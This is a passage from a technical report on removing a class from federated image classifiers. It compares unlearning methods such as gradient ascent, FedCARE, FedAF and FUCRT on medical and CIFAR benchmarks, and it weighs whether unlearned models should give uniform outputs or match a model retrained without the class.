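A model can stop predicting the removed class and also become bad at recognizing the others. For example, a model that labels every X-ray "fracture" never predicts pneumonia. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), the unlearning method UNSIR had 0.00% accuracy on the removed class but only 27.55% on the remaining classes, compared with 97.39% for SSD.

Muizz and colleagues saw similar collapses when they gave SSD and LFSSD only a few images of the class to remove. At worst, LFSSD's average accuracy on the nine remaining CIFAR-10 classes was 11.26%, close to the 11.11% expected from random guessing. They had tuned the methods for the full class, so the comparison is a little harsh, but a federation of phones with one or two examples each could easily have the same problem. Accuracy on the remaining classes reveals all of these failures, which is why the standard needs its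 second half.

### Four methods on medical images

*Lethe*, Chen and Shu's August 2026 benchmark, includes the most relevant test of this standard. The benchmark covers twelve unlearning methods, eight kinds of medical task (including outlining tumours and cleaning up CT scans), and requests to remove a client, a class or some of the examples. It tests class removal from images on five collections: blood cells (BloodMNIST), abdominal CT scans (OrganAMNIST), colon tissue (PathMNIST), retinal scans (OCTMNIST) and pictures from inside the digestive tract (Kvasir).

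These collections don't come divided by hospital, so Chen and Shu split each one among 20 simulated clients. They drew the shares from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1, which produces strong label skew. The classifier was a small convolutional network with 880,000 weights. They used four methods to remove class 2 from each collection and repeated everything with three random seeds.

Accuracy on the removed class was close to zero for every method, so by that measure alone all four succeeded. Accuracy on the remaining classes was another matter:

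| Method | Blood | CT | Colon | Retina | Digestive tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 64.0% | 71.9% | 58.9% | 51.2% | 63.6% |
| Pruning | 65.0% | 71.9% | 57.9% | 51.4% | 62.1% |
| FedQUIT | 64.9% | 71.3% | 58.1% | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| FedCARE | 27.3% | 8.5% | 18.7% | 51.1% | 13.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.8% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 37.3% | 14.4% |

Pruning and FedQUIT look slightly better than retraining on blood cells, but their results varied by about seven points between seeds, so the difference isn't meaningful. FedQUIT's six-point shortfall on the digestive tract is much larger than the variation between seeds there, so it is probably real.

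Gradient ascent destroyed the model. Its accuracy on the seven remaining blood-cell types was 7.8%, while random guessing would score about 14%. On every dataset, its accuracy was the same to three decimal places across the three seeds. The most likely explanation is that the model gives the same answer for every input.

The retinal scans support this. In the public training set, 37% of the scans left after removing class 2 show one disease, choroidal neovascularisation, which is close to gradient ascent's score of 37.3%. Another 51% show a normal retina, so a model that called every scan normal would do about as well as FedCARE, FedQUIT, pruning or even the retrained model. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the methods from the retina column.

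### Why gradient ascent runs away

The trouble comes from the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. The slope of the loss with respect to that label's score is p − 1. Ordinary training raises p towards 1, so the slope approaches zero and the model stops changing once it has learned an example. Ascent lowers p towards 0 instead, which makes the slope steeper. When pneumonia has a probability of 50%, the slope has a size of 0.5. By the time the probability has fallen to 1% and the model no longer predicts pneumonia, the size has grown to 0.99.

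Raising the loss has no natural end point, because the loss has no maximum. It is 4.6 when the model gives the class a probability of 1%, and 13.8 at one in a million. Each further step changes weights that the other classes depend on. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, warn that several such steps are likely to produce an arbitrary model, much like a random one. *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025) adds that the gradients can grow out of control.

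Gradient ascent can work if it stops early. It worked in the CIFAR-10 test by Dhasade and colleagues, where it stopped after two rounds. Chen and Shu ran five passes at the original training's learning rate, with nothing to limit the ascent, and five recovery rounds were not enough to repair the model.

Halimi and colleagues proposed limiting gradient ascent by requiring the client to keep its weights within a fixed distance of the average of the other clients' models. When Chen and Shu used this method to remove a client from the blood-cell federation, accuracy on the remaining clients' data was 17.7%, compared with 7.3% for gradient ascent without the limit and 60.4% for retraining. The limit helped, but the distance they chose was far too large.

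### Why FedCARE did not recover

FedCARE also uses ascent, and its protection for the other classes can fail if the steps are too large or the artificial images are poor. The ascent can then damage the feature extractor. Li and colleagues freeze the feature extractor during recovery, so the clients could not repair it and could only fit a new last layer to the damaged features.

This is a plausible account of the failure, but Chen and Shu did not test it. FedCARE almost matched retraining in Li and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 test, which had the same α of 0.1 but fewer clients and a larger network. Strong skew seems to be part of the problem in the colon-tissue federation. When Chen and Shu removed a client from it at α = 0.1, FedCARE kept 21.5% accuracy on the remaining data, against 55.3% for retraining. At α = 0.5, where the skew is milder, it kept 68.0%, against 67.1% for retraining. They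 also found that FedCARE became unstable when each client had fewer examples.

The collapse on images depends on the networks and settings used as well as on the methods, since neither method fails everywhere in the benchmark. Chen and Shu also trained models to answer questions about medical images by choosing from 30 common answers, and then removed one answer. On radiology questions from the VQA-RAD collection, the retrained model scored 47.3% on the remaining answers, gradient ascent 48.7% and FedCARE 49.0%. On two other collections, neither method scored more than a point below retraining.

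### When one client holds the whole class

Chen and Shu also removed a client that was the only one with examples of some class, as West is for tuberculosis. On blood cells, the retrained model scored 67.4% on the remaining data and FedCARE scored 38.8%. Six other methods, including FedQUIT, stayed within five points of the retrained model on all three collections tested. The eighth method, BFU, scored exactly 0% on all three. A model that always predicted one of the remaining labels would get at least a few examples right, so BFU's model may always predict the removed label, or the runs may have failed.

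Chen and Shu report no accuracy on the removed class for this test, so these results cover only half of the standard, and a method that did nothing might score very well on them.

Their conclusion that sole-holder requests widen the differences between methods is true mainly of FedCARE on blood cells. There, FedCARE was only four points behind retraining when an ordinary client left the federation, but nearly 29 points behind when a sole holder left. On CT scans, the gap instead shrank from about 21 points to four.

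They find more broadly that methods which look the same when removing a client differ when removing a class. There is good reason to expect this. In the colon-tissue federation, the original model got only 5.4% of the departing client's examples right and the retrained model got 2.3%, so a method can pass the client-removal test by barely changing the model. To stop the model from predicting a whole class it used to recognise, a method has to change the model substantially, which can do harm.

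The claim is stronger than the evidence for it, though. Chen and Shu tested only four methods for removing a class on images. Gradient ascent had already collapsed when they removed a client, and FedCARE had already done badly on CT scans and colon tissue. Pruning and FedQUIT preserve accuracy but are hard to tell apart on four of the five collections. A simple mask would probably have done as well as these two, but Chen and Shu didn't include one. They do note that a model can match the retrained model's accuracies while its features still group the removed class together.

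### Where the removed class's images go

Two models can have the same pair of accuracies but label images of the removed class very differently. On CIFAR-10, the mask and UnAct have almost identical Δ values, 0.09 and 0.08. But when Muizz and colleagues tested both models on images of the removed class, the masked model matched the retrained model's label 62.4% of the time, and UnAct matched it only 31.4%.

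Romandini and colleagues caution in their version of the standard that the model should not simply swap the removed class for another one. Suppose the unlearned model calls every pneumonia X-ray tuberculosis. The doctors at North would then isolate patients unnecessarily. If the model called half of them fractures instead, the doctors would have a different problem, but the accuracy on pneumonia would be zero in both cases.

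## The view that the model should choose at random among the remaining classes

In their survey, Romandini and colleagues also write that an unlearned model given an example of a removed class should ideally "produce an outcome at random between the remaining classes". They state this in one sentence and give no argument for it. Elsewhere they call for predictions that are indistinguishable from a retrained model's. The two requirements agree only if retrained models also choose at random.

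### Two meanings of "at random"

Suppose a federation removes trucks from a model trained on CIFAR-10. Nine classes remain, and the test set contains 1,000 images of trucks. Choosing at random could mean that every truck image gets a uniform output, with a probability of 1/9, or 11.1%, for each remaining class. Entropy measures how close an output comes to this:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₉ ln p₉)

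The entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one label. It reaches its maximum, ln 9 = 2.197, when all nine probabilities are 1/9.

Choosing at random could also mean an even spread over the class as a whole, so that each remaining label goes to about 111 of the 1,000 truck images. An even spread puts no limit on how confident the model is about any one image. Here are three imaginary models:

| Model | Output for each truck image | Entropy | Labels of the 1,000 images |
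|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 1/9 for every class, ties broken by chance | 2.197 | About 111 for each class |
| Confident | 100% for one class, which varies from image to image | 0 | About 111 for each class |
| Leaning | 11.2% for aeroplane, 11.1% for each other class | 2.197 | 1,000 aeroplanes |

The confident model spreads its labels evenly across the remaining classes, but none of its individual outputs is uniform. The leaning model's outputs are almost perfectly uniform, yet it labels every truck an aeroplane because aeroplane always has a slightly higher probability than the other classes.

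Software could instead pick a label at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Uniform outputs would then spread the images evenly, with roughly 100 to 120 in most classes. But the same X-ray could get a different diagnosis each time a doctor submitted it.

Romandini and colleagues don't say which meaning they intend. Their survey includes one check on how predictions spread over the classes and another on how far outputs are from uniform.

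### The case for a random answer

The most natural argument is that a model with no knowledge of trucks has no basis for preferring one wrong label to another, so it should treat them all alike. Parts of this argument appear in the literature, but the step from having no knowledge to having no preference is this report's reconstruction. Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, train a model towards uniform outputs so that it treats removed examples "as if it has no prior knowledge about them".

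Another reconstructed argument builds on the survey's warning against swapping one class for another. For example, a model that had ten diagnoses but no longer predicts pneumonia might see 1,000 patients with pneumonia and 100 with tuberculosis, and label all the tuberculosis cases correctly. If it also calls every pneumonia case tuberculosis, 91% of its tuberculosis diagnoses are wrong. If it spreads the pneumonia cases evenly over the nine remaining diagnoses, that share falls to 53%. But the model makes 1,000 mistakes either way, and the even spread adds errors to eight other diagnoses.

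Uniform outputs have a further advantage if users can see the probabilities. A doctor who reads "tuberculosis, 11%" knows not to rely on it. *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition* (Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed argument of this kind. In its example, someone posts a photo of a harmless birthmark on a health forum, and an error corrupts the file. An insurer runs the photo through a public skin-disease model, which classifies it as melanoma with high confidence, and the insurer denies the person coverage.

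Training the model to give a deliberately wrong answer wouldn't solve the problem, because a wrong answer can also do harm. A false "benign" might please the insurer but mislead a doctor. With only two labels, anyone who knows the answer is deliberately wrong can work out the original one. Ashiq and colleagues conclude that a maximally uncertain output is fairer and more robust. Their argument is about individual images that need protection, but it also applies to a removed class if the danger comes from confident answers.

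The view seems to carry over well to face recognition, although this application is also a reconstruction. In a system with 200 people, removing one leaves 199, and a uniform output for the removed person's photograph gives each of them a probability of about 0.5%. A door that opens only for a match above 90% would stay shut. A model that confidently matched the removed person to a lookalike could open the door under the lookalike's name or put the lookalike under suspicion. Spreading confident matches evenly across the 199 people would be no better, since the model would still identify each photograph as someone else.

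Aiming for uniform outputs also has a technical advantage. Khosrowshahli and colleagues measure how far an output is from uniform with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for C labels is ln C − H, where H is the output's entropy. This value always lies between 0 and ln C, so training has a natural end point, which gradient ascent lacks.

### When every class is equally far from every other

Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, provide the strongest formal case. They build on neural collapse, a pattern that researchers have observed in classifiers after long training. The features of each class gather around one direction, and these directions end up equally far apart. If the model has C classes and each direction is a vector of length 1, the product of any two is

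vᵢ · vⱼ = −1/(C − 1)

The last layer's weights line up with the same directions. With ten classes, a truck's features therefore give a score of 1 for truck and −0.11 for each of the other nine classes, up to a common scale factor.

Le and colleagues remove the class by subtracting the part of the features that points in the truck direction:

z′ = z − (z · v)v

In this idealised model, a typical truck image scores zero for all nine remaining classes, so softmax gives each class a probability of 1/9. Real truck images vary a little around the typical one, so their outputs are nearly uniform. If they vary equally in all directions, each remaining class gets the highest score equally often.

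But the result depends more on assuming equal distances than on the subtraction. The nine other scores were already equal at −0.11, so hiding the truck score would also have made the output uniform. If trucks are closer to automobiles than to frogs, hiding the truck score favours automobiles.

Le and colleagues checked the assumption by measuring the angles between the classes' weights on three datasets. The average was very close to the ideal, but a few pairs could still be much closer together than the rest. They also describe the classes of CIFAR-100 as more entangled than those of CIFAR-10. In any case, neural collapse is a pattern among classes that the model trained on, so we can't infer from it where a retrained model would place the features of a class it never saw.

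The subtraction works well when judged by accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it left 0.00% accuracy on the removed class and 94.97% on the others, compared with 94.68% for the retrained model. A mask can achieve much the same accuracy, so these figures are not evidence that the outputs became uniform.

### Random labels

The simplest way to train for randomness is to give each example of the removed class a random wrong label and continue training. The result depends on how often the labels change. If the client draws a new label every time it uses an image, its average loss on that image is

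−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₉) / 9

This is lowest when every probability is 1/9, so the training favours uniform outputs. If the client draws the labels once and keeps them, a large network can memorise them and may then resemble the confident model in the table, at least on the training images.

In a federation, the clients also need the full list of remaining labels. North has only pneumonia and fracture X-rays, so if it drew only from its own labels, it would relabel all 120 pneumonia X-rays as fractures. Random labels are supposed to avoid such a fixed substitute.

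Le and colleagues tested random relabelling on a single machine, using only images of the removed class. On CIFAR-10, the model still labelled 23.20% of that class correctly, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 94.47% to 87.42%. On CIFAR-100, it still labelled 11.00% of the removed class correctly, and accuracy on the others fell from 77.69% to 61.98%. Much of this damage probably came from training only on the removed class. Recovery rounds might repair it, but they would push the model away from random answers, because they include no randomly labelled examples.

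### The incompetent teacher

In *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023) replaced random labels with the outputs of an untrained network with random weights. Their method uses distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student starts as a copy of the original model. On the examples to forget, it imitates the untrained network, called the "incompetent" teacher. On the remaining examples, it imitates a competent teacher, which preserves what the model learned from them. Chundawat and colleagues tested the method on whole classes and random subsets of the data.

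An untrained network's answers about trucks aren't necessarily random, because its random weights can favour some labels over others for every input. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports such a bias in untrained networks used as teachers. A student that copied such a teacher perfectly could end up like the leaning model, with fairly flat outputs and the same top label for most trucks.

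According to Romandini and colleagues, a different obstacle to using the method in a federation is that it needs direct access to both the data to forget and the data to keep, and no single party has both. North, for example, has no tuberculosis X-rays on which to imitate the competent teacher.

### FedAF

FedAF, the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues, adapts the untrained teacher to federations. The client that wants to remove data works as follows:

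1. It creates ten networks of the same design as the shared model, with random weights, and doesn't train them.
2. It runs each example to be removed through all ten and averages their outputs.
3. It lowers the probability of the example's true label and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. It trains the shared model on the same examples with these new labels, and sends the result to the server for averaging.

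Suppose the ten teachers' average output for a pneumonia X-ray is 50% pneumonia, 30% tuberculosis and 20% fracture. A correction factor of 0.4 reduces pneumonia to 20%. The three numbers now add up to 70%, so rescaling them gives 29% pneumonia, 43% tuberculosis and 29% fracture. The new label contains no knowledge of pneumonia from the teachers, because they learned nothing about it. But it isn't uniform, and it still gives pneumonia some probability.

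The client doesn't train on the remaining data during the removal. Instead, it protects what the model knows with a penalty for changing important weights, a technique called elastic weight consolidation. The loss is

L = L(new labels) − L(old labels) + (λ/2) × ‖J(θ − θ*)‖²

Here θ is the current weights and θ* is the weights before the removal. The matrix J measures how sensitive the model is to each weight on the client's own data, and the client uses a compressed version of it to save time. Li, Zhang and colleagues set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 10. The minus sign in the middle means that FedAF also includes gradient ascent on the old labels. The penalty helps to limit the effect of this ascent, as does training for only a single pass over the data.

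Li, Zhang and colleagues tested FedAF with four clients on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of celebrities. They planted a trigger, a small pattern in the images of the class to be removed, and gave those images wrong labels. Before removal on CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the planted label 73.56% of the time, and the model's test accuracy was 82.04%. The table shows the results after removal, averaged over the ten classes:

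| Method | Trigger still works | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.54% | 81.04% |
| FedAF | 1.60% | 80.40% |
| FedAF without the penalty | 1.73% | 28.31% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.04% | 66.70% |
| Pruning | 58.36% | 72.95% |

FedAF took 9.29 seconds to remove a class from one client, compared with 891.46 seconds for retraining. Without the penalty, the new labels ruined the model. FedAF was also effective over three removals in a row. After the third, the trigger worked 2.36% of the time, and test accuracy was 80.15%.

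These results are good, but they don't test whether the model chooses at random among the remaining classes. The trigger test measures whether the planted label has gone, and neither it nor test accuracy shows how random the new answers are. Li, Zhang and colleagues use "class" to mean one client's share of a class, the narrower kind of request that *SCALE* also studies. FedAF could in principle remove a whole class if every client holding data from that class ran it.

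In a separate experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of replacement label: uniform, random, those from an untrained teacher, and the teacher's labels with the correction. They trained on the remaining data and the relabelled class together. Accuracy on the other classes of CIFAR-10 was about 90% or more with all four. But with uniform and random labels, the model still recognised most of the classes it was supposed to forget. With the teacher's labels it forgot most of them, and with the corrected labels it forgot all of them.

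Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that uniform and random labels are hard to learn and leave old knowledge behind. Part of this may have a simpler explanation. Their uniform label includes the true class, so a model can match it almost perfectly and still give the true class a slightly higher probability than the others. Accuracy would then be high even though the outputs were nearly flat. The correction lowers the true class's probability, which is what could keep accuracy high. Measuring the entropy of the outputs would have distinguished the two explanations, but they compared the labels by accuracy alone.

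### Training directly for uniform outputs

Researchers have continued to train for uniform outputs in 2025 and 2026, mostly on a single machine. Ashiq and colleagues combine two losses. One measures how far the outputs on protected images are from uniform, and the other is the ordinary loss on the remaining data. A weight θ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

θ × (distance from uniform) + (1 − θ) × (ordinary loss)

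They mostly use θ = 0.75, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 drops sharply above that. They measure success by subtracting the uniform probability from the model's highest probability. With ten labels, a top probability of 30% gives a distance of 0.20. On photographs of house numbers, their method made the model much less confident about the chosen images, cutting this distance by more than two thirds. Accuracy fell by only 0.01% on the remaining training data and 0.04% on the test data.

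Ashiq and colleagues insist that their method is not unlearning. They want the model to give uncertain answers even where a retrained model would be confident, and they don't mind if someone can tell which images they protected. Their work supports uniform outputs as a protection against misuse, but not as a sign that the model has forgotten anything.

Khosrowshahli and colleagues present their method as unlearning. To remove a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, spread over all classes, they trained the model towards uniform outputs on those images and ordinary labels on the rest. Their better version still labelled 98.57% of the removed images correctly, compared with 94.32% for a retrained model. They count this as a success because the model stayed close to the retrained one on several measures. But a model with no prior knowledge of the images would hardly behave this way, and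 the result shows that training towards a uniform output can leave the correct label as the top prediction.

The choice of labels to include matters more when a whole class is removed. Ashiq, Khosrowshahli and their colleagues spread the probability over every label. With ten labels, a uniform output would still give "truck" a probability of 10%, and if ties were broken at random, the model would classify about 100 of the 1,000 trucks correctly. The survey's ideal excludes the removed class, which a federation can achieve by masking that label or leaving it out of the target.

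In *PURGE*, Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) argue against uniform targets altogether. They removed one class from a CIFAR-10 model and used a membership inference attack to tell training images of that class from test images. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance. Training towards a uniform output over ten labels gave a score of 0.469. Their preferred target, which they call the model's natural confusion pattern, gave 0.496. They conclude that uniform outputs are artificial and easy for an attacker to detect.

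But their preferred target is probably almost uniform itself. They compute it by averaging the original model's outputs over all the remaining training data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the original model labels nearly all of them correctly, so the average must be close to 1/9 for each remaining class and zero for the removed one. The experiment seems to compare a uniform output over ten labels with one over nine, and the one over nine, which did better, is the survey's ideal.

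The difference in scores is also small. Jawandhia and colleagues ran most experiments only once, and scores for their preferred target ranged from 0.369 to 0.614 across nine tissue types in another dataset. The experiment gives little reason to reject uniform outputs over the remaining classes.

### Does ignorance of a class imply indifference?

A more basic weakness of the argument from ignorance is that a model trained without pictures of trucks has still learned about wheels and windscreens from automobiles. In a picture of a truck, these features are evidence for "automobile" and against "frog", so some wrong labels are better supported than others. Jawandhia and colleagues themselves expect a naturally trained model to concentrate its probability on a few similar classes.

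After the removal of pneumonia, the hospitals' federation has 500 tuberculosis X-rays and 320 fracture X-rays. Suppose a new X-ray shows a shadow that is four times as common in tuberculosis as in fractures. The odds are then 500 × 4 to 320 × 1, which gives tuberculosis 86% and fracture 14%. This calculation uses no information about pneumonia. Even if the image were uninformative, the odds would be 500 to 320, or 61% to 39%. A uniform output would be right only if the two labels were equally common and the image fitted them equally well.

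*MPRU* (2025) describes an output filter that accounts for such differences. It divides the removed label's score unequally among the remaining labels, in shares derived from the model's typical output for the removed class.

Uniform outputs can even require the model to retain information about the removed class. To give uniform outputs for trucks and confident ones for automobiles, a model has to distinguish between the two. This happens automatically in the idealised geometry of Le and colleagues, but where trucks resemble automobiles, something in the model has to treat trucks differently. An outsider who tested the model on pictures of many kinds of vehicle might then notice that only trucks get uniform outputs, and guess which class the federation removed.

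*RULER* (2026) reports a result that may reflect this kind of special treatment. Its experiments used a simplified incompetent teacher to remove records from tables of data. The resulting models passed the checks on their outputs, but when the removed records made up 1% of the data, the models' internal features for those records lay farther from those for the remaining records than under any of the four other methods. The experiments removed individual records, so the result may not hold for whole classes.

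This objection doesn't affect the arguments from harm, because they don't depend on what an ignorant model would do. But those arguments support uniform outputs much more than an even spread of confident answers. A model that confidently labelled half the pneumonia cases as fractures and half as tuberculosis would spread its answers evenly but be useless to a doctor. Labelling them all as tuberculosis might at least lead to an examination of the lungs. In face recognition, however, the most similar wrong answer may be the most dangerous.

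### Answering "unknown"

These seem to be arguments for a model that can decline to answer, which a softmax classifier can't do. A uniform output is the closest it can get.

The simplest remedy is to print the top label only if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise print "unknown". With nine remaining classes, a threshold of 50% would easily catch a uniform output. With two, a uniform output gives each label 50%, so the threshold has to be higher. A threshold of 80% would also catch the earlier X-ray to which the masked model gave a 73% probability of tuberculosis. But the software would also print "unknown" for every real fracture that the model recognised with only 75% confidence, and the hospitals would have to decide how many of those they could accept. A threshold also doesn't catch confident mistakes, even if they are spread evenly across the remaining classes.

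The clients could also add "unknown" as an extra label and train the model to use it. If they used pneumonia X-rays as the examples of "unknown", the model would still recognise pneumonia, but under a new name. That might suit the hospital with the unreliable heart-attack labels, whose doctors would at least know when to look for themselves. It would defeat the purpose if the federation had no right to the data. The clients could use other kinds of images as examples instead, but then the model might not apply the label to pneumonia.

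A classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each class doesn't need the extra label. It would still output yes for tuberculosis if a pneumonia X-ray looked enough like tuberculosis, and so might a model trained without any pneumonia cases.

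## The view that the model should answer as if trained without the class

A model trained without any pneumonia cases might call a particular pneumonia X-ray tuberculosis. Many researchers hold that an unlearned model should then call it tuberculosis too. More exactly, the unlearned model should give every input the same output distribution as the retrained model:

pᵤ(y | x) = pᵣ(y | x) for every input x and every remaining label y

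Here pᵤ(y | x) is the unlearned model's probability for label y on input x, and pᵣ(y | x) is the retrained model's. Neither model assigns any probability to the removed label. The equation applies to fractures and tuberculosis as well as pneumonia.

Fast methods rarely achieve this exactly, so it helps to measure how far a model falls short. Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Split Federated Unlearning*, average the difference over a collection of inputs Q:

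gap = average of d(pᵤ(· | x), pᵣ(· | x)) over the inputs x in Q

The function d can be any measure of distance between two output distributions. Chen and colleagues study federations in which each client runs the first layers of the model and a server runs the rest, but the formula applies to any federation.

The choice of Q can change d a lot. Suppose a test set has ten classes of equal size, and the unlearned model matches the retrained one perfectly on nine of them, but d is 0.5 on the removed class. The gap over the whole test set is only 0.05, which looks harmless, so a federation should compute the gap on the removed class separately.

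Baumhauer and colleagues defined a strict version of the standard for classes, which compares the models' weights, and a weak version, which compares only their outputs. They worked with the weak version because it is hard to understand how a neural network represents what it has learned.

Their weak version has a small flaw. It pools the outputs over randomly drawn inputs, so swapping a model's answers for two car images would leave the pooled outputs unchanged. The equation above rules out such a swap because it compares the answers input by input.

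### Why compare with a retrained model

The argument for this standard is that the hospitals want a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on pneumonia X-rays, which is true of a model retrained without them. If the unlearned model answers differently from the retrained one, the difference comes from the pneumonia X-rays, the removal method or chance. The hospitals want to avoid differences from the first two sources.

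The standard also gives a target for every input, which is the retrained model's answer. The rule "never predict pneumonia" doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. A rule to choose at random would specify this for pneumonia X-rays, but it doesn't apply to a fracture X-ray, or to a blurred one that could show either of the remaining conditions.

The same standard also works for removing a client, where zero accuracy and random answers would both be the wrong target.

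Matching a model retrained without the class also helps privacy. If the outputs are the same on every input, someone who can only query the model learns no more about the removed examples than they could by querying the retrained one.

### The survey's two ideals

Romandini and colleagues, whose survey states the random-choice ideal, also adopt this standard. They write w̄ for the unlearned model's weights, wʳ for the retrained model's, and g for any function that tries to extract information from the weights. The two models are indistinguishable if

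KL(g(w̄), g(wʳ)) = 0

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For approximate unlearning, the divergence only has to stay below a small threshold.

This view conflicts with the random-choice ideal whenever a retrained model prefers some labels to others. Suppose a model retrained without cars gives a car image probabilities of 75% for truck, 20% for plane and 5% for frog. An unlearned model that matches these probabilities fails the random-choice ideal, at least if that ideal means a uniform output, while one that gives each label a third doesn't match the retrained model. In experiments, retrained models mostly choose classes similar to the removed one, so this conflict does occur in practice.

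Romandini and colleagues don't discuss it. They state the random-choice ideal for removing classes, but their table of metrics lists distance from a uniform output as a check only for removing clients and single examples. Their definitions and requirements use the comparison with retraining throughout, so it is the better guide to what the survey means by unlearning. The more recent survey by Ng and colleagues defines the objective only by closeness to the retrained model. For classes, it adds that the model should lose its ability to classify the removed class.

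### FUCRT: relabelling the class as its neighbours

Guo, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Through Transforming*, built a federated method around what retrained models do. They noticed that examples of a removed class end up among similar remaining classes, so they train the shared model to put them there. Their method is called FUCRT, and they presented it at the computer-vision conference ICCV. Guo, Tian and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in an earlier version of the paper:

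1. Each client runs the shared model on its examples of the removed class. For every example that the model labels correctly, the client notes the second most probable class and its probability.
2. The client adds up these probabilities for each class. The class with the highest total becomes a candidate, along with any class whose total reaches a set fraction of the highest. Clients with too few correctly labelled examples skip this step.
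3. The server collects the candidate sets. It finds the most common set size, n, and keeps the n classes that appear in the most sets.
4. Each client relabels every example of the removed class with whichever class in this global set the model currently finds most probable.
5. All the clients train the model on their relabelled data, with two extra losses that keep their features consistent.

In an invented example, four clients hold car images. A class needs at least 60% of the highest total to become a candidate.

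| Client | Truck total | Plane total | Ship total | Candidate set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 12 | 5 | Truck |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 3 | Truck, plane |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 2 | Truck |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 2 | Plane |

Three of the four sets have one member, so the global set has one member too. Truck appears three times and plane twice, so every client relabels its cars as trucks, even client 4, which would have chosen plane. If the global set had contained both classes, the clients would have relabeled each car image as the likelier of the two.

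Label skew makes this agreement necessary. If some clients trained the model to label cars as trucks and others trained it to label them as planes, the server would average conflicting updates. Even after a vote, a client with many cars and no trucks would have only relabelled cars as examples of trucks. Training on them could make its local model represent trucks differently from the other clients' models.

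The extra losses address this by contrastive training, which pulls the features of examples with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. The local loss does this among a client's own examples. For the global loss, each client computes the average features of each of its classes and sends these averages, called prototypes, to the server. The server averages them across clients and sends them back, and each client pulls its examples towards the shared prototype of their label. The full loss is

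L = L(labels) + λ₁ × L(local) + λ₂ × L(global)

with both λ₁ and λ₂ set to 0.3 by default. Clients without any cars also train with these losses. The prototypes add little traffic. With ten classes, they come to 5,120 numbers, compared with about 11 million weights in the model.

### What FUCRT achieves

In the ICCV version, Guo and colleagues test FUCRT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and EuroSAT (satellite images of Europe). They compare it with retraining, further training on the remaining classes, gradient ascent, pruning and four other federated methods. According to the supplement to *Forgetting Through Transforming* (2025), 20 clients took part in every round, and a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5 produced the label skew.

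After FUCRT, the model had 0% accuracy on the removed classes. Guo and colleagues report that FUCRT beat the best earlier methods on the remaining classes by an average of 2.96% with even data and 3.78% with skewed data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the remaining classes was 90.06% with even data and 89.82% with skewed data. FUCRT also cut unlearning time by 19.13% to 96.38%.

The 2024 version has the same CIFAR-10 results for FUCRT and gives a full comparison for the other datasets. The table shows accuracy on skewed data for the classes that remain after a tenth are removed.

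| Dataset | Original | Retrained | FUCRT | Pruning | Further training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.14% | 85.44% | 89.82% | 85.68% | 90.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.65% | 77.00% | 74.88% | 69.71% | 76.59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.59% | 87.54% | 90.95% | 85.17% | 91.19% |
| EuroSAT | 84.40% | 86.69% | 87.38% | 81.00% | 92.58% |

Further training alone did well on the remaining classes, but accuracy was still 17.16% on the removed class of CIFAR-10 and 48.98% on the removed classes of CIFAR-100. Recovery rounds therefore can't always be relied on to finish an erasure.

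On CIFAR-10, the FUCRT model's accuracy is more than four points higher than the retrained model's. Guo and colleagues count this in its favour, and anyone using the model would probably agree. But if the aim is to match the retrained model, higher accuracy is also a deviation. The original and retrained models may simply have needed more training, which would make the difference harmless. Further training alone did raise accuracy even more. Alternatively, the FUCRT model may have kept features it learned from cars that help it recognise trucks, which would be leftover influence from the removed class. Accuracy can't show which explanation is right.

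FUCRT also isn't designed to match the retrained model's output distribution. For a relabelled car, it trains the model towards a 100% probability of truck, even if a retrained model would give 75%. The supplement defines success by three conditions, none of which refers to the retrained model: the features of removed examples lie close to those of the substitute class, the old label's probability is near zero, and outputs on the remaining data stay close to the original model's.

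The supplement also contains a proof that the features converge to those of the substitute class. Over T training steps, the smallest squared distance so far shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. But the proof assumes that the distance between the features is never more than a constant times the size of the gradient. That is a strong assumption, because it means training can settle only where the features have merged.

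Guo and colleagues tested in 2024 how much each part of the method contributes. Relabelling the removed class as a similar class evidently does less damage than relabelling it as a random one, which lowered accuracy on the remaining classes from 89.82% to 89.24% on skewed CIFAR-10 and from 90.95% to 86.20% on skewed Fashion-MNIST. Dropping the local loss reduced accuracy on skewed CIFAR-10 to 20.87%.

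The global loss, meant to make the clients agree, mattered much less. Without it, accuracy fell by 0.05 points on skewed CIFAR-10 and 3.97 points on skewed EuroSAT. With even data, it fell by 0.08 and 4.42 points. In these experiments, the shared prototypes helped about as much without label skew as with it, although the reasoning about skew is sound.

### Tilted reweighting

In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (2025, revised 2026), Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram try to estimate the retrained model's whole output distribution with a method they call tilted reweighting (TREW). They tested it only on centrally trained models.

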